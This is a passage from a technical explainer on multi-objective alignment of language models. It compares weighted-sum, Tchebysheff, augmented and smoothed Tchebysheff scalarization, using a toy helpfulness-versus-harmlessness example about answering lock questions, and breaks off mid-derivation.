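where $H$ is the entropy. In other words, the penalty is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward for text that is likely under the reference model.

However, the weighted sum now covers the front of the penalised objectives, which isn't quite the front of the rewards. Lu and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a simulated one-legged robot with four strengths of the entropy term, from 0.02 to 0.8. Stronger terms made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance dropped.

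Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, argue for smooth Tchebysheff scalarization over entropy terms. They accept that the attainable set is convex, but object that weighted sums give outcomes that are ambiguous or cluster at the corners, and that a strong entropy term fixes this only by changing the objective. They prove that smooth Tchebysheff scalarization gives a single Pareto-optimal point for each set of positive weights without changing the objective. Their theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and their experiments are on control tasks, so it is unclear how much this matters for a language model that is already trained with a KL penalty. But their argument doesn't depend on the front having non-convex parts, which makes it harder to answer than Bao and colleagues' argument.

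### A user receives one response

The convexity argument is about averages, but each user who asks about a lock receives a single response. With the even mixture of A and B, half the users get full instructions and half get a refusal. No user gets the only compromise available, which is a response with general remarks and the suggestion of a locksmith.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have a precise way to describe this disagreement. Let $u$ be a *utility function*, which turns a vector of rewards into a single number for how good the outcome is. There are two ways to apply it to a random policy:

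- The *utility of the expected rewards* is $u(\mathbb{E}[r_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[r_m])$. Average each reward over the responses, then apply $u$ once.
- The *expected utility* is $\mathbb{E}[u(r_1, \dots, r_m)]$. Apply $u$ to the rewards of each response, then average.

The literature calls them the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR). If $u$ is a weighted sum, they are equal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For other utilities they can differ a great deal. Suppose a response is only as good as the lower of its two rewards:

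| Policy | Expected rewards | Utility of the expected rewards | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A or B, evenly at random | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

The mixture is the best policy by one measure and ties for worst by the other. A weighted sum can't express the preference for C in the last column, because every choice of weights rates A or B above C.

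In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues explain that the utility of the expected rewards suits a policy that the same user runs many times, because the rewards accumulate. If each run serves a different user, expected utility fits better. Expected utility also suits a patient choosing a treatment, who *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) notes cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average patient's. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the similar example of a commuter who needs to arrive on time every day. For repeated investments, the utility of the expected rewards fits better, because gains in one round can offset losses in another.

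A chatbot that answers many people looks more like the medical case. Even a single user may not benefit from averaging, since a refusal today doesn't make up for a dangerous answer last week. The mixture offers little protection against someone who wants response A, because they can ask again. If each reply is independent, they have about a 97% chance of seeing A at least once in five attempts.

Averaging harmlessness over all conversations can also make sense for a developer who worries about the total number of burglaries a model assists. By that standard, and ignoring retries, a policy that refuses half the time does half as much damage as one that never refuses. Helpfulness, however, matters to each user separately, so the two rewards may call for different treatment.

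Expected utility is linear in the response probabilities, so by that measure a policy that picks the best response to each prompt does at least as well as any policy that randomises. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) concludes that the front's non-convex parts are worth having when the user's utility is non-linear, the measure is expected utility and the aim is a deterministic policy. Researchers have studied this case much less, because most published algorithms optimise the utility of the expected rewards or assume a weighted sum.

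*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) redefines Pareto-optimality to apply to the whole distribution of returns, not only the averages. Its motivating example is autonomous driving, where the spread of outcomes matters. The spread also matters in the lock example, because always giving C guarantees 0.4 on both rewards, while the mixture guarantees nothing on either.

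### Deterministic decoding

Developers can also remove the randomness by having the model choose the most probable token at every step. The convexity argument then no longer applies for a single prompt. The policy gives A, B or C, and C is Pareto-optimal again.

Qiu and colleagues work out what each scalarization can find in both cases. For deterministic policies, they give a counterexample in which the weighted sum misses some Pareto-optimal choices. It is a bandit problem, where the policy makes a single choice among several actions, much like a model with one prompt and a few possible responses. Their results for strictly positive weights are:

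| Scalarization | Random policies allowed | Deterministic policies only |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Finds every Pareto-optimal policy, but many can share the same weights | Finds only Pareto-optimal policies, and may miss some |
| Tchebysheff | Finds every Pareto-optimal policy, and some that are only weakly Pareto-optimal | The same |

When policies can be random, weighted-sum and Tchebysheff scalarization can reach the same points on the Pareto front, but Tchebysheff scalarization gives developers more control over which point they get. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). A weighted sum with equal weights scores every mixture of the two the same, whereas the Tchebysheff rule lets a developer pick out each mixture with its own weights. The Tchebysheff rule reaches more of the front only when policies must be deterministic.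 Qiu and colleagues' training methods rely on mixing policies, and they leave an algorithm for the deterministic case as an open problem.

That greater reach is also less useful when a model has many prompts to answer. Suppose half the users ask about a door lock and half about a bicycle lock, with the same three responses and rewards for each. A deterministic policy can answer A to one question and B to the other, for expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which again dominates answering C to both. With 1,000 equally common prompts like these, a deterministic policy can reach points along the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.001. Averaging over prompts therefore has nearly the same effect as choosing between A and B at random.

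This can be a sensible compromise when the prompts differ in how dangerous they are. The model answers the less dangerous ones in full and refuses the rest, and each change in the weights moves a few prompts from one group to the other. If the prompts are alike, the split is as arbitrary as the coin toss, and the person who asks about the bicycle still isn't referred to a locksmith.

With a KL penalty, the result also depends on how probable each response is under the reference model. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the weighted sum is 0.5 for A and B and 0.4 for C. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against C by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, about 2.7, and does the same for B. If the reference model gives A and B 20% of the time each and C 60% of the time, the trained policy gives C about 36% of the time and A and B about 32% each. A developer who then always takes the most probable response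 gets C, even though the policy was trained on a weighted sum. Choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always find the most probable response, but with short answers it often will. With a smaller $\beta$ of 0.05, the factor rises to about 7.4, and A and B become more probable than C.

### Networks that can't represent every mixture

So far we have assumed that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. In practice, training adjusts the parameters of a network, and a network of limited size may be able to represent two policies but not their mixture. The network's attainable set can then be non-convex even when random responses are allowed.

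Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that this happens in a simple case. Their network predicts $k$ quantities from the same input, one for each of $k$ tasks. It compresses the input linearly into $q$ shared features, and a separate output layer for each task makes a prediction from those features. If there are at least as many features as tasks, every task can reach its best possible result at once. With fewer features, improving one task can make another worse. Hu and colleagues analysed the two extremes of this case, $q = 1$ and $q = k - 1$.

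With a single feature, the network does well on a task to the extent that the feature lines up with that task's ideal predictions, in the same or the opposite direction, since the output layer can flip the sign. As a result, the attainable set consists of several curved surfaces, and a balanced outcome can lie in the valley where they meet. Hu and colleagues found that weighted sums still reach the whole front if and only if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. With more than three tasks, this result requires mild technical assumptions.

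In one example, three tasks have equal size, and the ideal predictions for any two have a correlation of −0.2. Flipping the signs of tasks can make at most two of the three correlations positive. The best balanced feature explains 36% of each task, measured by squared error. Another feature explains 60% of each of two tasks and nothing of the third. Three networks that each use such a feature for a different pair of tasks average 40% on every task. Because this average exceeds 36%, no weighted sum can select the balanced network, even though no single network beats it on all three tasks.

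With only two tasks, flipping one sign always removes a negative correlation, so in this model weighted sums reach the whole front. The simplest alignment problem, with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, also has two objectives. But Hu and colleagues estimate that the probability of randomly chosen tasks meeting the condition falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

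They also tested the prediction on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the forces that move a robot arm. They chose three tasks that fail the condition and solved the problem with 100,000 random sets of weights. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, with a large gap in the middle. Two adaptive gradient methods, MGDA and a variant of it, found solutions inside the gap.

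It's unclear how far this carries over to language models. Hu and colleagues note that they cover only linear networks with shared inputs, and that an extension to non-linear networks may be difficult. The source of the conflict also differs. Their tasks have separate outputs and compete only for features, so a large enough network removes the conflict. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, both depend on the same response, and a larger network can't make full instructions for opening a lock harmless. Extra capacity does let the network represent more mixtures, which brings its attainable set closer to the convex one.

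Hu and colleagues' remedy is to keep two networks and choose between them at random for each input. This makes the attainable set convex again, whatever the size of the networks. A chatbot company could do the same by sending each request to one of two models at random. It would have to store both models, and each response would still come from only one of them.

### Weighted sums in earlier experiments

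Hu and colleagues were partly replying to two 2022 studies in which weighted sums had done surprisingly well. Researchers had by then proposed many specialised optimisers for networks that learn several tasks, and most of the papers reported that their optimiser beat adding up the losses.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, checked these reports using a weighted sum with the same weight on every task, combined with standard regularisation to limit overfitting. On image-recognition and reinforcement-learning benchmarks, no specialised optimiser consistently did better, and most needed more computation. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised optimisers had worked partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

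In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) traced the trade-off curve for translation models trained on two language pairs at a time, such as English to French and English to Chinese. They varied the share of training examples from each pair between 10% and 90%, which is equivalent to varying the weights. They then trained the same models with several specialised optimisers, and each result fell on the curve that the weighted sums had already traced. The optimisers' extra gradient computations also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When Xin and colleagues used that extra time to train a deeper model with an ordinary weighted sum, the whole curve improved.

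Hu and colleagues don't dispute these findings, but they object that Xin and colleagues explain them with a theorem for convex losses, when the losses of neural networks aren't convex. The results may not conflict in any case. The translation experiments had two tasks each, and the linear theory predicts no gap for two tasks. Kurin and colleagues included a benchmark with 40 tasks, but they compared methods on it by average accuracy. An average is a weighted sum, so this comparison doesn't favor a method that finds a balanced outcome in a non-convex part of the front.

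Both studies are also poor tests for non-convex parts, because each specialised optimiser produces only a few points and might miss such a part by chance. Still, if the translation models' front had been strongly non-convex, one might have expected at least one of the optimisers to produce a point off the curve.

### What measurements exist

There is little direct evidence on the shape of language models' fronts. The safety and helpfulness scores of Plaut's tool-using agents lay near a straight line, with enough scatter to hide a shallow dent. The scores were also averages over many tasks, and averaging fills in dents that may exist on individual tasks. Detecting those dents would require scoring many responses to the same prompt on both rewards and checking whether good compromises like C fall below the line between the extremes.

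To show that a front of average rewards has a non-convex part, researchers would need a model that none of the models trained with weighted sums dominates, but that lies below the line joining two of them. Its distance below the line would have to exceed the variation between repeated training runs. Even then, a developer who cared only about average rewards could do better by sending each request to one of those two models at random.

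## How does Tchebysheff scalarization reach the outcomes that a weighted sum misses?

In a weighted sum, a high score on one reward can make up for a very low score on another. Under Tchebysheff scalarization it can't, because an outcome is only as good as its worst shortfall. The developer fixes an *ideal point* $z$, which is at least as good as the best attainable value on each reward separately, and positive weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. The *shortfall* of an outcome $r$ on objective $i$ is $z_i - r_i$. The rule selects the outcome that solves

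$$\min_{r}\; \max_{i}\; \lambda_i (z_i - r_i).$$

Lin and colleagues trace it to papers by Bowman (1976) and by Steuer and Choo (1983).

In the lock example, response A (full instructions) has the best helpfulness score and response B (a refusal) has the best harmlessness score. Both scores are 1, so the ideal point is (1, 1), which no response attains. With equal weights:

| Response | Rewards | Weighted shortfalls | Largest |
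|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rule selects C, the general remarks about locks, which no weighted sum can select. C has the smallest entry in the last column for every weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625, so the weights don't have to be finely tuned. The rule selects A above that range and B below it.

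### A corner in place of a line

The difference is easiest to see in the shape of the level sets. The outcomes whose largest weighted shortfall is at most $t$ are those with

$$r_i \ge z_i - \frac{t}{\lambda_i} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

With two rewards, this region is a quadrant that extends up and to the right from a corner. The corner is at the ideal point when $t = 0$ and moves away from it along a ray as $t$ grows. The optimum is the first attainable outcome that the quadrant touches.

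A weighted sum can select an outcome only if the half-plane beyond some line through it contains no attainable outcomes. Tchebysheff scalarization needs only the quadrant above and to the right of the outcome to be empty, which means that no attainable outcome beats it on both rewards. For a point in a dent in the Pareto front, every line through the point has attainable outcomes beyond it, but the quadrant is empty, so Tchebysheff scalarization can still select the point.

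On the inward-bending front $r_2 = (1 - \sqrt{r_1})^2$, with equal weights, the corner moves down the diagonal from (1, 1) until it meets the front at (0.25, 0.25). An equally weighted sum has its lowest value on the front at that point.

### Aiming at a chosen outcome

To select a particular Pareto-optimal outcome $p$, choose the weights so that the ray passes through it:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1/(z_i - p_i)}{\sum_j 1/(z_j - p_j)}.$$

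All the weighted shortfalls at $p$ are then equal.

Suppose the model has another cautious response, E, which only explains how to find a reputable locksmith and scores (0.3, 0.6). Its shortfalls are 0.7 and 0.4, so the weights are proportional to 1/0.7 and 1/0.4, or about (0.364, 0.636). With these weights, E's largest weighted shortfall is 0.255, compared with 0.364 for B, 0.382 for C and 0.636 for A. No weighted sum selects E, because a mixture of 35% A and 65% B scores (0.35, 0.65), which is higher on both rewards.

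The formula divides by the shortfall on each reward, so it fails for an outcome that has the ideal value on some reward. On the inward-bending front with $z = (1, 1)$, no positive weights select the end point (1, 0), because its shortfall on the first reward is zero and giving up a tiny amount of that reward slightly reduces the much larger shortfall on the second. With $z$ moved to (1.1, 1.1), weights of about (0.917, 0.083) select (1, 0). Lin et al. and Qiu et al. therefore place the ideal point slightly beyond the best attainable values. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) likewise requires a reference point strictly better than every outcome.

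Developers also have to estimate those best values, normally by optimising each reward separately. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm maintains an extra policy per objective to do this. Overestimating the values does not reduce coverage, but it changes which outcome each set of weights leads to. For example, if $z$ were (2, 2), the weights aimed at E would be about (0.452, 0.548).

### The theorem and its proof

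When $z$ is strictly better than every attainable outcome on every objective, an outcome is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if it is a Tchebysheff optimum for some strictly positive weights. Lin and colleagues credit this result to Choo and Atkins (1983).

For one direction, suppose some attainable $q$ beats a Tchebysheff optimum $p$ on every objective. Then every shortfall of $q$ is smaller than the matching shortfall of $p$. Because the weights are positive, the largest weighted shortfall of $q$ is also smaller, which contradicts $p$ being an optimum.

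For the other direction, suppose $p$ is weakly Pareto-optimal and choose the weights so that all its weighted shortfalls equal the same number $c$. If an outcome $q$ had a lower score, all its weighted shortfalls would be below $c$, so it would beat $p$ on every objective. This contradicts the weak Pareto optimality of $p$. Neither argument depends on the shape of the attainable set. The corresponding result for weighted sums needs convexity because its proof uses a separating hyperplane.

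Different weights can select the same Tchebysheff solution. With A, B, C and E available, every weight on helpfulness between about 0.462 and 0.625 selects C. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) describes the relation between Tchebysheff solutions and the Pareto front as one-to-one, which is therefore too strong in general. The paper also proves a local version of the theorem for problems with equality constraints: an outcome is locally weakly Pareto-optimal exactly when it is a local optimum of the scalarized problem for some positive weights. The local version is closer to what gradient training can achieve, because training a network is not guaranteed to find the global optimum.

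### Ties with dominated outcomes

The theorem's weakness is that it guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality. Suppose response F is as helpful as C but less risky, with rewards (0.4, 0.7). F dominates C, but both have a helpfulness shortfall of 0.6. With equal weights, this makes the largest weighted shortfall 0.3 for each. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts, so an optimiser could return either response.

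Qiu and colleagues prove that if the optimum is unique, it is Pareto-optimal. They also prove that for every Pareto-optimal outcome there are weights for which all the optima have exactly its rewards. For example, the weights (1/3, 2/3) do this for F, which scores 0.2 while C scores 0.4. But a developer who doesn't already know the front can't tell which weights have this property.

Random policies avoid many of these ties. Answering F 90% of the time and A 10% of the time gives expected rewards of (0.46, 0.63), which beat C on both rewards, so C is no longer even weakly Pareto-optimal.

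The standard repair is the *augmented* Tchebysheff rule, which *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* credits to Steuer and Choo. It adds a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls:

$$\min_{r}\; \left[\max_{i}\; \lambda_i (z_i - r_i) + \rho \sum_i \lambda_i (z_i - r_i)\right], \qquad \rho > 0.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$ and equal weights, C scores $0.3 + 0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.306$ and F scores $0.3 + 0.01 \times 0.45 = 0.3045$, so F wins. Improving any objective now lowers the score, so a dominated outcome can never tie with one that dominates it.

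*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* scales all criteria to run from 0 to 1 and sets $\rho$ to 0.001, so the maximum still determines almost everything. A larger $\rho$ makes the method behave more like a weighted sum, which can miss Pareto-optimal responses. Suppose the available responses are A, B, C and one that scores (0.399, 0.9). C is Pareto-optimal by only 0.001 in helpfulness, so few developers would mind losing it. With $\rho = 0.01$, no weights select C, because the sum term makes the other response's 0.5 advantage in harmlessness outweigh that margin.

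### What the weights mean

The weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates between objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where each weight is a mineral's price per kilo. If one mineral costs twice as much as another, two extra kilos of the cheaper mineral make up for losing one kilo of the more expensive one, no matter how little of the more expensive one remains.

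Tchebysheff weights set the ratio between shortfalls. Where the ray from the ideal point meets the front, $\lambda_1(z_1 - r_1) = \lambda_2(z_2 - r_2)$, so if helpfulness has twice the weight of harmlessness, its shortfall is half as large. The front determines how much harmlessness must be given up to reach this ratio, and the weights don't limit that loss. If helpfulness has the largest weighted shortfall, no gain in harmlessness makes up for a further loss of helpfulness.

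When only a few outcomes are available, the weighted shortfalls are usually unequal. For example, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness still selects C from A, B and C, although C's weighted shortfalls are 0.36 and 0.24. Lin and colleagues accordingly state that the equality holds under mild conditions.

The same weights can lead to different outcomes under the two rules. On the outward-bending front $r_2 = 1 - r_1^2$, equal weights select (0.5, 0.75) in a weighted sum and about (0.62, 0.62) under the Tchebysheff rule with $z = (1, 1)$. The outcome also depends on how a formulation applies the weights. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* warns that some formulations use inverse weights. With two rewards, dividing each shortfall by its weight instead of multiplying has the same effect as swapping the weights.

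Control over proportions is useful even on a convex front. Consider again the developer who wants a policy to answer A 70% of the time and B the rest, which no weighted sum of the rewards could single out. If the policy answers A with probability $p$, its expected shortfalls are $1 - p$ and $p$. Equalising them gives

$$\lambda_1 (1 - p) = (1 - \lambda_1)\, p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \lambda_1.$$

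A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness produces exactly the 70% mixture, and a small error in the weight produces an equally small error in the mixture.

C still loses if the developer applies the rule to expected rewards, because the even mixture of A and B has weighted shortfalls of 0.25 and C has 0.3. C wins only if the developer applies the rule to each response before averaging, which gives 0.3 for C and 0.5 for the mixture.

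### Max-min alignment

If the weights are equal and every reward has the same ideal value, the lowest reward has the largest shortfall. Minimising the largest shortfall then means maximising the lowest reward, so the *max-min* rule is a special case of Tchebysheff scalarization.

Chakraborty and colleagues brought max-min to language models in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF. Their method uses several reward models, each of which captures different preferences, and aims to avoid neglecting the people whom a single averaged reward would overlook. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, write its objective as

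$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_k(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The rewards need a common scale. If one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the minimum reward always comes from that model and the other models have no influence.

Wang and colleagues also show how max-min relates to the weighted sum. Write $J_k(\pi)$ for the expected value of reward $k$ minus the KL penalty. Because $J_k$ is concave in the response probabilities, a minimax theorem gives

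$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; J_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_{w}\; \max_{\pi}\; \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi).$$

On the right-hand side, the policy is optimal for a weighted sum whose weights make that optimal value as low as possible. For example, suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference model answers A 80% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time, and so does the optimal policy for a weighted sum with a weight of about 0.431 on helpfulness. Solving the max-min problem gives this policy without a search for the weight but, as the convexity argument implies, weighted sums can reach the same policy.

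The best policy for a weighted sum is proportional to the product of the single-reward policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. A developer who has already trained one policy per reward can therefore combine them without further reinforcement learning. MPO does this after estimating the max-min weights from sampled responses.

### The kink at the optimum

Gradient methods work poorly with the Tchebysheff rule because the maximum has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, and the optimum usually lies at such a kink. For mixtures of A and B with equal weights, the quantity to minimise is $0.5 \max(p, 1 - p)$, whose slope is $-0.5$ below $p = 0.5$ and $+0.5$ above it. Starting from $p = 0.52$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves by 0.05 to $p = 0.47$, then back to 0.52, and keeps alternating between the two. On a smooth function, the slope shrinks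 near the minimum, so the steps shrink too. Here the slope stays the same size, so the optimiser has to reduce the step size itself, which slows progress.

Lin and colleagues give the standard rates for convex problems. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, a subgradient method (gradient descent adapted to functions with kinks) needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, while gradient descent on a smooth function needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 iterations versus 100. These are worst-case figures, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex, so they indicate the difficulty but don't predict training times. The rule is well known, but Lin and colleagues say the kink is why it is rarely used in gradient-based optimisation. They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation.

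Another remedy, which keeps the exact rule, is to minimise a bound $t$ subject to $\lambda_i(z_i - r_i) \le t$ for every $i$. This moves the kink into the constraints. When the environment is small and fully known, the result is a linear program. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* reports that Perny and Weng (2010) used such a program to find any chosen policy on the front. This approach is impractical for a language model because there are far too many possible responses.

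Qiu and colleagues instead use the fact that the largest of several numbers equals their largest weighted average. Their algorithm keeps a second set of weights, shifts them toward whichever objective currently has the largest weighted shortfall, and improves the policy for the resulting weighted sum. They prove that it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

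### Rewards that arrive over several steps

The other practical fault appears when a task takes several steps and each step has its own rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* illustrates it with two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0), an ideal point of (3, 3), equal weights and $\rho = 0.01$. The total reward is (3, 3), which matches the ideal point, so its penalty is 0. But an algorithm that computes a penalty for each step and adds them gets 1.515 per step, or 3.03 in total. A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied to each step or to the total reward.

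Value-based reinforcement learning depends on this kind of addition. Methods such as Q-learning use the Bellman equation to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. The equation defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next. With the Tchebysheff rule, the best action can also depend on rewards the agent has already collected, which the equation leaves out.

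In the survey's example, utility is the smaller of two reward totals, so the best choice depends on what the agent has already collected. The agent can choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3), the first choice brings its totals to (7, 7) and the second to (3, 8), so the first is better. If it has collected (5, 0), the totals are (9, 4) and (5, 5), so the second is better.

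*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) used the rule in Q-learning anyway. The agent stores a separate estimate for each objective. For each action, it finds the largest weighted distance between these estimates and the ideal point, then picks the action for which that distance is smallest. The paper tested it on Deep Sea Treasure, a simulated task in which a submarine has to trade travel time against treasure value. All ten treasures lie on the Pareto front, which bends inward throughout. With weights in steps of 0.1, the Tchebysheff version learned optimal policies for eight treasures and the weighted sum for two.

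Van Moffaert and colleagues stated that their algorithm was guaranteed to converge given enough exploration. A year later, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) wrote that the Bellman equation no longer holds for this rule and that nobody had proved convergence to the optimal policy, although the results could still be good.

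In one of the 2013 experiments, a single run with the weights fixed at 0.4 for time and 0.6 for treasure found six different optimal policies. This was presented as an advantage because it gives the user more to choose from. But it is a drawback for a developer who sets the weights to get one particular trade-off, because the weights did little to determine the result. This may be partly because the algorithm kept moving the ideal point as it found better values.

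An agent can get around this problem by treating the rewards it has collected so far as part of its current situation, which restores the missing information. According to the survey, one such method converges to the correct policy but learns slowly, because it has many more situations to learn about. Another option is policy search, which adjusts the policy directly. It doesn't use the Bellman equation, so it can optimise the Tchebysheff rule unchanged.

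The problem doesn't arise for a chatbot that receives its rewards only once, for a complete response. The developer can compute each response's largest weighted shortfall and use its negative as an ordinary single reward, which even a value-based method can handle. This is the version of the rule that ranks C above the coin toss. If an agent earns separate rewards for each tool call or conversation turn, the developer has to total each reward over the whole episode before computing the largest weighted shortfall.

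## What does smoothing the Tchebysheff function gain, and what does it cost?

To remove the kink that hampers gradient descent, Lin and colleagues replace the maximum in the Tchebysheff rule with a log-sum-exp function, which is smooth everywhere. Written for rewards, their rule minimises

$$g_\mu(r) = \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i (z_i - r_i)}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the weights, $z$ is the ideal point, $m$ is the number of objectives and $\mu > 0$ is the *smoothing parameter*. When $\mu$ is small, the exponentials exaggerate the differences between the weighted shortfalls so much that the largest one makes up nearly the whole sum. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\mu$ then gives back roughly that shortfall.

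If the largest weighted shortfall is $M$, the sum is at least $e^{M/\mu}$ and at most $m$ times that, so

$$M \;\le\; g_\mu(r) \;\le\; M + \mu \log m.$$

With two objectives and $\mu = 0.1$, the smooth function overstates the maximum by at most 0.07. The error is largest when the weighted shortfalls are equal and close to zero when one is much larger than the rest. Because the error varies in this way, smoothing penalizes balanced outcomes relative to unbalanced ones, and balanced outcomes are often what a developer chose the Tchebysheff rule to find.

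### A weighted sum whose weights move

The gradient of the smooth function with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, g_\mu = -\sum_i \lambda_i \alpha_i \nabla_\theta r_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\lambda_i (z_i - r_i)/\mu)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda_j (z_j - r_j)/\mu)}.$$

The shares $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so each step of gradient descent is a gradient ascent step on a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights $\lambda_i \alpha_i$ recomputed as the rewards change. The objective with the largest weighted shortfall has the largest share. Without smoothing, it has a share of 1 until another objective's weighted shortfall becomes larger, and then that objective has a share of 1 instead.

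In the lock example, suppose a policy gives full instructions (A) with probability $p$ and refuses (B) otherwise, with equal weights and the ideal point at (1, 1). At $p = 0.52$, the weighted shortfalls are 0.24 and 0.26. With $\mu = 0.1$, the shares are 0.45 and 0.55, so the gradients of the two rewards nearly cancel and the slope is 0.05, compared with 0.5 under the exact rule. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves $p$ from 0.52 to 0.515, then 0.511, and settles at 0.5 instead of bouncing back and forth as it does under the exact rule.

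The optimiser can still oscillate if $\mu$ is too small. The second derivative at $p = 0.5$ is $1/(4\mu)$, which grows as $\mu$ shrinks, so a step size of 0.1 converges only if $\mu$ is above 0.0125. At $\mu = 0.01$, the policy ends up alternating between about 0.482 and 0.518.

This trade-off also affects convergence rates. For convex problems, Lin and colleagues state that with a suitable $\mu$, an optimiser can get within $\varepsilon$ of the exact Tchebysheff optimum in on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ iterations. Keeping the smoothing error below $\varepsilon/2$ requires $\mu$ to be at most $\varepsilon/(2 \log m)$, which makes the curvature grow like $1/\varepsilon$. With that much curvature, the standard bound for plain gradient descent is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, the same as for the subgradient method. Getting the $1/\varepsilon$ rate requires an accelerated method,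 which uses momentum. Plain gradient descent converges faster if $\mu$ stays fixed, but to the optimum of the smooth function, which can differ from the exact one.

A very small $\mu$ can also cause numerical overflow. With a weighted shortfall of 0.5 and $\mu = 0.005$, the exponential is $e^{100}$, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic. Lin and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the largest weighted shortfall from each one before exponentiating, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

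### No ties with dominated outcomes

Lin and colleagues prove that if all the weights are positive, every optimum of the smooth rule is Pareto-optimal for any value of $\mu$. This is because if one outcome dominates another, at least one of its terms in the sum is smaller and none is larger, so its score is strictly lower. If some weights are zero, the theorem guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality, unless the optimum is unique.

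Under the exact rule, C, with rewards (0.4, 0.4), tied with F, with rewards (0.4, 0.7). Under the smooth rule with $\mu = 0.1$ and equal weights, F scores 0.320 and C scores 0.369, where lower is better. The smooth rule therefore breaks the tie in favor of F, as the augmented rule does, but without an extra term or a second parameter to set.

As $\mu$ shrinks, the smoothed function still favors the better outcome in theory, but the preference becomes too weak to train on. Consider a policy with expected rewards of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness that could become less risky without becoming less helpful. Its weighted shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.2. At $\mu = 0.1$, harmlessness gets 27% of the weight in the gradient. At $\mu = 0.005$, it gets about two billionths, so training would barely reduce the risk.

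### How small μ has to be

With A, B and C available and equal weights, the scores are as follows (lower is better):

| μ | A and B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.307 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.501 | 0.369 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.647 | C |
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.993 | A or B |
| 10 | 7.185 | 7.231 | A or B |

C wins if $2e^{0.3/\mu} < 1 + e^{0.5/\mu}$, which holds when $\mu$ is below about 0.61. Above that value, changing the weights doesn't help, because shifting weight toward either objective raises C's score and lowers that of A (for helpfulness) or B (for harmlessness). At $\mu = 1$, the smooth rule therefore doesn't select C under any pair of weights, and neither does the weighted sum.

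The resemblance is no accident. When $\mu$ is large, each exponent is close to zero, so $\exp(s_i/\mu) \approx 1 + s_i/\mu$, where $s_i = \lambda_i(z_i - r_i)$. The smooth function is then approximately

$$g_\mu(r) \approx \mu \log m + \frac{1}{m} \sum_i \lambda_i (z_i - r_i).$$

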